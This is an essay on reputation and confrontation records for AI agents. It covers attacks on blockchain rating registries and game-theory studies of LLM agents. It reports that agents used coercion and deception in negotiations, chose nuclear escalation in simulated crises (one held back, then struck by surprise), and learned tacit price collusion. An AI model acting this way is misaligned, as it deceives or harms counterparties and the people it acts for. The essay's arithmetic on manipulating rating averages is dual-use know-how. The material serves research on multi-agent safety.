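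Suppose one client gives an agent 90 out of 100 for quality, and another enters 1 under "reachable", meaning yes. Both reports are favourable, but their average is 45.5. Averaging each tag separately does not always solve the problem, because on Ethereum some people used the tag "review" for scores out of 5 and others used it for scores out of 100.

A plain average is also easy to manipulate because the register accepts ratings up to 10³⁸, positive or negative. If an agent has n ratings averaging m, one more rating of (n + 1)t − nm moves the average to any target t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to 0.

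Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still raise an agent's average by submitting several high ratings. Five perfect scores would raise the average of an agent with ten ratings from 85 to 90. Most agents have few ratings, so the median agent needs only one perfect score to reach 90. The fee for one rating is typically 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base.

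The median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in payments, 259 times the fee. The comparison is rough because an attacker would capture only part of an agent's business, but even 1 percent of 70 cents would more than pay for the attack.

The standard's designers never intended a plain average of ratings to serve as a trust score. Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, a draft from before the launch, warns that false identities can distort unfiltered results and leaves other services to determine which raters deserve trust. That approach is reasonable, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such system for judging raters exists yet, and any service that calculates scores from these ratings must rely on the same poor evidence.

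The proposed remedies also depend on each other. Attackers can shift a median once their ratings outnumber the honest ones. Rated agents on Base have 4.3 ratings on average, so five false ones would usually be enough. Even outnumbering 1,552 honest ratings would cost about $4 at Base's typical fee. Proof of payment does not prevent this, because sellers can pay themselves through false accounts, as on eBay. Xiong and colleagues therefore also recommend counting accounts that share a funder or a verified identity as one rater. They have not built or tested these remedies.

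### Ratings that fade within days

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. An agent can look up a score before using something and submit a rating from 0 to 1 afterwards, with written reasons. Cairn keeps scores close to 0.5 until enough ratings come in, so one rating of 0 lowers a newcomer's score from 0.5 to only 0.458, while ten such ratings lower it to 0.18.

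Each rating loses half its weight every three days. This suits tools, which can break or improve overnight, but it punishes cheating very lightly. If a cheat gets ten ratings of 0 and then stops working, its score recovers to 0.28 after three days and 0.44 after nine.

A boycott can make the record even less informative. In simulations, Cairn identified lying agents almost perfectly when others chose partners at random. When the others dealt only with agents that scored at least 0.5, Cairn's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 1.00 to 0.07, because nobody was rating the liars anymore. The record can keep identifying bad agents only if someone continues to test them.

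Cairn also depends on most raters being honest. Malicious raters did little damage while they were a small minority, but as their share approached half, nearly all honest agents began to look bad. Anyone who can easily create false identities can reach that share.

Popularity scores cannot replace such ratings. Chard and colleagues had a language model judge comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The model's judgments were unrelated to the agents' "karma", the site's popularity score. A second model's judgments mostly matched the first's, but both models could be making the same mistakes.

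### Limiting what a false reputation can cost

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues designed and tested as a prototype, limits how much money a false reputation can put at risk. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to other agents. A buyer can pay an unfamiliar seller only through a chain of agents who trust one another, and each payment uses up trust along the chain. A good rating restores that trust and adds a direct link from buyer to seller, while a bad rating makes the loss permanent.

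Suppose honest agents extend a total of $20 of trust to a cheat and all its false identities. The identities can extend each other millions of dollars of trust, but honest buyers can never have more than $20 at risk with the whole group at one time. In tests, a method that counted positive ratings let through 10,000 times as much money with 10,000 false identities as with one, while AgentValve's limit stayed the same.

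The limit applies at any one moment, so total losses can still grow. A cheat can earn more trust with honest work, or keep cheating buyers who don't notice the fraud before the deadline for ratings. A missing rating counts as neutral, which frees the trust for the next payment. Malicious buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by giving bad ratings. If chains can have up to six links, each dollar these buyers pay honest agents can destroy at most $5 of trust.

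The system also blocks many honest payments while trust is scarce. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and found that it could carry only half of the payments they tried, even with the loosest settings. Nearly all payments went through in larger, denser artificial networks. Someone must also choose the first trusted agents. A bad rating protects only buyers whose payments would use the same links, so punishment stays within a group of connected agents, much as it may have among the Maghribi traders.

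### What better identification would fix

Naming services make it harder to impersonate a known agent. Ethereum's *ERC 8107* would let agents endorse or reject whoever controls a name in the Ethereum Name Service, which gives blockchain addresses readable names. A shared name could also combine an agent's ratings from several blockchains. Xiong and colleagues found no significant relationship between the same agents' scores on different blockchains. But a name does not show whether its owner is honest, and one person can have many names.

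An agent's identity also does not show which software is running. Hawkins (2026) points out in *Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents* that a digital key works equally well for an honest agent and a secretly altered one. In the *ERC-8004* thread, a developer worried that an agent's identity does not include its language model, although different models can behave very differently. The reply was that validators could check the model when it matters. No Validation Registry is in use, so buyers cannot yet get this check through the standard.

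Secure hardware can prove which program ran. A developer posting as maceip in the *ERC-8004* thread wants each check to cover the program, the agent, what the agent was allowed to do and who gave it permission. Such checks would expose a hidden change of software, but they wouldn't show that the program is good or stop a cheat from running a thousand verified raters.

Identifying raters also reduces their privacy. Anyone can already link all the ratings that one client has given an agent, and *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* warns that this could reveal how the client trades.

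### Whose record is it?

Thousands of copies of a single model can run at once. The person or firm that runs an agent can change its model or instructions overnight. ERC-8004 attaches ratings to the agent's token, while Cairn attaches them to the name or address of a service, whatever software runs the service.

A separate record for each copy of an agent would show what that copy did. But an operator could delete a copy with bad ratings and start an identical one, and people cheated by one copy would learn nothing about the others.

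A record for the whole model would help with screening, since copies of a model share many habits, but it would do much less to discipline operators. If one operator tells an agent to cheat, everyone using that model gets a worse record, and each operator affects the shared record too little to have much reason to protect it. The large borrowing groups in Guatemala had the same problem. The model's developer would have a reason to improve it, but cannot control every instruction operators write.

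Operators are a better target for discipline, because they can correct an agent's behaviour and lose business if they don't. Their records also survive a change of model. But someone has to verify who they are, or they can escape a bad record by registering under a new name.

An agent's owner may not be its operator. On Base, a contract belonging to the platform Olas holds 605 identities linked to separate services. If records were kept by owner, these services would all share one, and a good service could suffer for a bad one's conduct.

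Attaching ratings to a token creates a different problem, because the buyer of the token also gets a record that somebody else earned. Liu found that 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum moved to another wallet within about two weeks. Many of these moves may not have been sales, since some platforms register agents in bulk and then hand them out. But a market in good records would attract cheats. Suppose a record brings an honest owner $5 a week. With a weekly discount factor of 0.95, that future income is worth $95 now. A cheat who could use the record to collect $500 in advance payments before bad ratings appeared could outbid an honest buyer.

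It therefore seems best to attach the record to a verified operator and note in each rating which agent, model and version did the work. Buyers could then give less weight to ratings from before an update, and an operator who took over an agent would not inherit the previous operator's good reputation. The record should carry over from one version to the next, because otherwise an operator could erase bad ratings with a trivial update.

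## Would shared confrontation histories deter AI agents or provoke them?

Agents that act for different owners will sometimes make demands of each other. A buyer's agent may threaten to post a bad rating unless the seller cuts its price, or two delivery agents may want the same loading bay. A confrontation history would list each demand and threat, the response, and any losses from a fight. Before making a demand, an agent could look up how its target had responded to earlier demands.

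No published study appears to have directly tested how a shared record of past confrontations affects AI agents. Researchers have put AI agents into games of attack, threat and bargaining, but no agent in those games could look up what its opponent had done to anyone else.

### How AI agents attack and threaten

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports on 320 games played by GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. In each round, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. An agent did best by attacking a passive rival and worst by staying passive while a rival attacked. Both sides did better if neither attacked than if both did.

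| Version of the game | Games with an attack | Began in the first round | More than one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 | 27 of 52 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81% | 59 of 65 | 51 of 65 |
| Two agents, known to last ten rounds | 100% | 60 of 80 | 52 of 80 |
| Two agents, unknown length, public messages | 43% | 33 of 34 | 7 of 34 |

Most attacks came before the agents had any history to go on. GPT-5 reasoned that attacking guaranteed it would avoid the worst payoff. Messaging reduced attacks in the first round, even though agents could not read each other's messages until the second. Expecting to talk later seems to have made some agents more willing to wait. Expecting later rivals to read about an attack might have a similar effect, but the game could not show this because it ended with the first attack, so no agent faced the consequences of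 a reputation for attacking.

Models that rush to attack in this game may avoid risk in others. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including chicken, in which two players head for a collision and both do worst if neither swerves. Twenty of the models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking. Caution can explain both results, because a cautious player swerves in chicken but attacks in Chupilkin's game, where waiting exposes it to the worst outcome. The same record of past fights could therefore make an agent give way in one kind of dispute and attack first in another.

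Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. After a model made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight available actions that involved a concession or surrender. The scenarios may have encouraged this, since some included warnings that backing down would mean losing allies or that the opportunity might not come again.

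The models also reasoned about onlookers who did not exist in the game. Claude, playing against a copy of itself, wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". It then chose a large nuclear campaign. A record that real rivals could read would give such a model more grounds for this reasoning.

Threats are also risky in ordinary bargaining. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had pairs of agents negotiate a meeting time for their users. Agents instructed to coerce the other agent, and given tools to penalize it, got their preferred time in 53.5 percent of negotiations, compared with 2.7 percent for agents instructed to be fair. But 44.7 percent of the coercive negotiations ended with no meeting, mostly when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the other agent refused.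 Coercive negotiations were limited to eight turns and the others to twelve, so some of the failed ones might have ended in a deal with more time. Deceptive agents did better than coercive ones, getting their preferred time in 69.7 percent of negotiations, with only 13.4 percent ending without a deal.

### What a record of standing firm is worth

A numerical example illustrates the case for deterrence. Suppose that an agent loses 1 by yielding to a demand and 3 by fighting it. The discount factor is 0.9, and in every period rivals challenge an agent known to yield. An agent that always yields then loses 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total.

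If the agent resists, it loses 3 in the first fight. Suppose its record then cuts the chance of a challenge to 0.1 in each later period. The expected loss from later fights is 0.3 per period, or 2.7 in present value, so the total expected loss from always resisting is 5.7.

| Chance of a challenge after the first fight | Cost of always resisting | Cost of always yielding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 10 |
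| 0.26 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 16.5 | 10 |

Resisting is better than giving in only if the chance of a challenge falls below about 0.26. If a record only halves the number of challenges, an agent that resists ends up much worse off than one that always gives in.

AI agents can learn to be deterred, at least when they experience the punishment themselves. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models to set prices against a rival that copied the agent's last price. The agents learned to keep their prices high because the rival would match any cut. In Payne's crises, the few successful attempts at deterrence came from models that had already carried out a threat. These agents were responding to what an opponent had done to them, whereas students in the Princeton experiments also avoided defenders who had fought other challengers. Nobody has yet shown that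 AI agents do the same.

### When challengers have reputations too

The example assumes that a challenger fights whenever it meets resistance. If the challenger also loses 3 in a fight, and nobody keeps a record of challengers, it does better to drop the demand than to fight. The agent can then resist without losing anything.

If the record also shows which challengers back down, and every later target resists those that did, a challenger that backs down gains nothing from future demands. One that fights loses 3 now, but if nine in ten later targets yield to it, it earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 per period, worth 5.4 today, so fighting leaves it 2.4 ahead. It will fight as long as it expects more than five in six later targets to yield.

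Each side now has much more at stake than the demand. To avoid a record of backing down, the challenger would accept a loss of up to 5.4 in a fight, and the agent would accept a loss of up to 7.3 if each later fight still meant a loss of 3. If neither gives way, they lose a total of 6 over a demand worth 1.

Both agents may be right to fight if most of their later opponents are less determined. Once most agents have built a record of standing firm by fighting, few targets will yield, so challengers gain little from making demands. A supporter of deterrence could argue that the early fights are justified because they lead to a lasting peace.

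That peace would be hard to keep among AI agents because developers change them so often. Affonso found that cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games fell from 50.3 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 percent with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. Rivals may reasonably doubt that a new version will fight just because the old one did, so the new version, like a new national leader, might have to prove that it will.

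Payne argues that a reputation for carrying out threats can itself speed up a conflict. When Claude played against itself, each side found the other highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2, which also found each other highly credible, played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. Each pair played only one game, and the difference between the models seems to explain the results better than credibility does. Rivals can use a trustworthy record to predict what an agent will probably do, but they may predict that it will attack.

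### Copies, speed and decisions made in advance

Many copies of an agent can share one record, which raises the stakes of each dispute. Suppose 1,000 copies face challenges like those in the example, and rivals treat a single concession by one copy as proof that all of them yield. A record of standing firm saves each copy 0.7 in each later period, which over time is worth 6.3 per copy, or 6,300 in total. The operator would therefore rather have one copy lose 6,300 in a fight than give up something worth 1.

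This is an extreme case, because rivals who see thousands of disputes may largely ignore one concession. But copies share many habits, so a threat that worked on one will probably work on another. An operator could avoid the problem by letting copies make small concessions often enough that no single one seems to reveal a weakness.

Speed raises the stakes in a similar way, because when agents meet every minute, the next dispute matters almost as much as the present one. With a discount factor of 0.99 in the example, a single agent would accept a loss of up to 70 from fighting over a demand worth 1. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) predicts that agents will negotiate at ever higher frequency and cites flash crashes in high-frequency trading as a warning. Agents that retaliate automatically could fight hundreds of times before an owner noticed. But a firm agent could also establish its record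 within minutes. An operator could limit the damage by capping what an agent may spend on fights before asking a person.

Designers can also decide in advance how an agent will respond to threats, sometimes without realising it. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, found that the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 refused to swerve in 96 percent of chicken games, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions always swerved. The 8-billion version scored 69.6 out of 100, and the others scored over 87. Opponents could not see how a model had played before, so its record of refusing could not deter them. With a shared history, opponents would have known to swerve, and the 8-billion version would probably have earned more.

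An owner who saw this might deliberately choose a stubborn model. If rival owners did the same, their agents would come into conflict, and neither could back down after discovering that the other was equally stubborn. Unlike a person in a dangerous quarrel, an agent may have been built so that it cannot reconsider.

Owners can prepare for threats more safely. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give an agent an extra goal that draws threats away from what its owner cares about. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the owner's business. The owner can make the agent care just as much about the rival burning $100. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out that threat, the owner's business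 is unharmed.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested this on 101 scenarios. Telling a model about the extra goal worked badly. Having the model detect such a threat, translate it into the ordinary kind and answer the translation in a separate prompt worked much better. Further training worked about as well but had more side effects. Rivals must also believe that the agent cares equally about both kinds of threat, and a confrontation history could help by showing that it had responded to both in the same way. But the method only makes failed threats less harmful, so an agent that often yields will still receive plenty of threats.

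### Finding the agents that give in

A shared history would help aggressors choose their targets. In Smith and colleagues' scheduling test, coercion improved the aggressor's results in 9 of the 18 pairs of models and worsened them in 7. An agent that could look up earlier negotiations would threaten the models that had given in and be polite to the rest. It would win more of its demands and waste less time on failed ones, so threats would bring it better results even if no target changed its behaviour.

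In Payne's open-ended crises, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Opponents believed its announcements and escalated because they expected no strong response. GPT-5.2 lost every game it played against another model in these crises.

But a record of restraint can mislead an aggressor. When a crisis had a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won six of eight games against the other models. In one game, it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, just after Gemini had cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it said it would. An agent that reads a history of yielding needs to know what was at stake each time, because an opponent that gave up something minor may still fight for something more valuable.

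Exact logs make it easier to find such patterns. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained a program to recognise simple strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move, and used it to classify language models from their logged choices. They studied cooperation games with older models, but the same approach could probably estimate how large a threat it takes to make an agent give in.

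Whether a target does better to yield or resist depends on how thoroughly rivals search the record. Suppose that in the first example, once an agent is known to yield, rivals challenge it only half the time. An agent that always yields then loses 5.5, slightly less than the 5.7 it would lose by resisting. If the record lets every rival find it, it loses 10 by yielding. A searchable list of agents that yield can therefore lead agents to resist when they would otherwise have yielded.

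### Recording who made the demand

A record keeper could instead mark the aggressor, as in the hawk–dove game. If the record also left out whether the target yielded, aggressors couldn't use it to find easy targets.

In another example, an agent gains 1 from making an unprovoked demand, but others then refuse to trade with it. That trade is worth 0.3 per period to the agent, and the discount factor is still 0.9.

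| Others refuse to trade for | Loss to the agent | Does it deter a demand worth 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 periods | 0.93 | No |
| 5 periods | 1.11 | Yes |
| 6 periods | 1.27 | Yes |

Five periods of exclusion are just enough if the record is always right. If the keeper blames the wrong side one time in ten, the expected loss from five periods falls slightly below 1, so six are needed. Deterring a larger demand takes a longer exclusion, but the agent loses only 2.7 even if the exclusion is permanent. Trading partners cannot deter an agent from demanding something worth more than all its future trade with them. An agent that can easily take a new identity, a possibility *Tempting the Agent* (2026) discusses, would lose even less.

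Other agents must also be willing to refuse to trade. Tran and Yu tested whether pricing agents punish by making two copies of a running market and forcing one agent to cut its price in one of them. Any difference in its rival's behavior had to be a response to the cut. Only one of nine untrained agents punished the cut, and most agents that wrote about price wars never waged one. Models trained against a rival that kept undercutting them learned to match its cuts but not to wage the costly price war that would have stopped it. They rarely tried one, so they had little chance to learn that it would be profitable. Refusing to trade is simpler than waging a price war, but agents may be just as slow to learn it when it means giving up a profitable deal, so operators would probably have to build in a rule to refuse.

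Even a perfect log may also leave it unclear who started a dispute. In 27 of the 52 two-agent games in Chupilkin's basic version that ended in an attack, both agents attacked at the same moment. A record keeper could mark both agents or neither, but could not use the order of events to decide. In other disputes, the log may begin too late. Suppose a seller delivers late, the buyer withholds payment, and the seller threatens to cancel the next order. The log includes the threat, but the buyer's agent may have caused the delay by changing the order in an unrecorded phone call.

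Accidents raise a similar problem. In Payne's simulation, the program sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was informed. This happened in 86 percent of games. The opponent saw an attack and couldn't tell that it was unintended. Some models then decided to exploit the fear their accident had caused. Every attacker has a reason to claim an accident if no record can contradict it. A log of an agent's decisions, kept where the agent couldn't edit it, would separate accidents from deliberate attacks.

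Even so, a record of unprovoked demands seems safer than a record of who stood firm. When a record of demands contains mistakes, some innocent agents lose trade and some aggressors go unpunished, but a record of who stood firm gives agents a reason to fight even when every entry is correct.

### Reading the policy instead of the history

Software agents can also let others inspect the rules they follow, which people cannot do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write programs to play for them, and each program can read the other before it chooses. A program can, for example, cooperate only if it finds that the other will cooperate too. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) extends the idea to model weights, company bylaws and government constitutions.

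A firm agent would gain if rivals could read its policy beforehand, because it would not have to fight to prove that it will resist. In the first illustration, an agent that always resists loses 5.7, including 3 in the first fight. If its policy were readable, the chance of a challenge would be 0.1 from the start, and it would lose only 3 in total.

Shared histories would hurt an agent that bluffs, meaning one that resists only to build a reputation and will yield once others find this out. If others have a 10 percent chance of finding out each period, the agent loses 9.0 by bluffing, still less than the 10 it loses by yielding from the start. At 20 percent it loses 10.2 by bluffing, so it might as well yield.

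Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, prove a more general version of this for a monopolist that fights early rivals so that later ones will think it is committed to fighting. In the classic model, even a small chance that the monopolist is committed keeps rivals out for most of a long game. Dilmé and Kolb add independent news about whether it is committed. If the news is weak, rivals still stay out. If the news is informative enough and fighting is costly enough, an uncommitted monopolist cannot keep them all out, however patient it is and however long the game. Partial inspection could therefore prevent some fights meant only to impress others.

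But a program's behaviour is hard to predict from its code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Analysing the code proved so unreliable that the top programs ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead. A language model's weights are far harder to read than those short programs, and its behaviour also depends on instructions that its owner may keep private. A rival could test a copy of the model with many threats, but it would still need proof that the copy matched the agent it was about to face.

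Reading an agent's policy can also expose its weaknesses more precisely than reading its history. Suppose an agent would lose 3 in a fight and yields to any demand for less than that. Its history shows only which demands it has accepted so far, but anyone who reads its policy will demand 2.9 every time. Owners should therefore publish only rules that still protect the agent once rivals have read them, such as refusing every unprovoked demand, whatever its size, and never making one.
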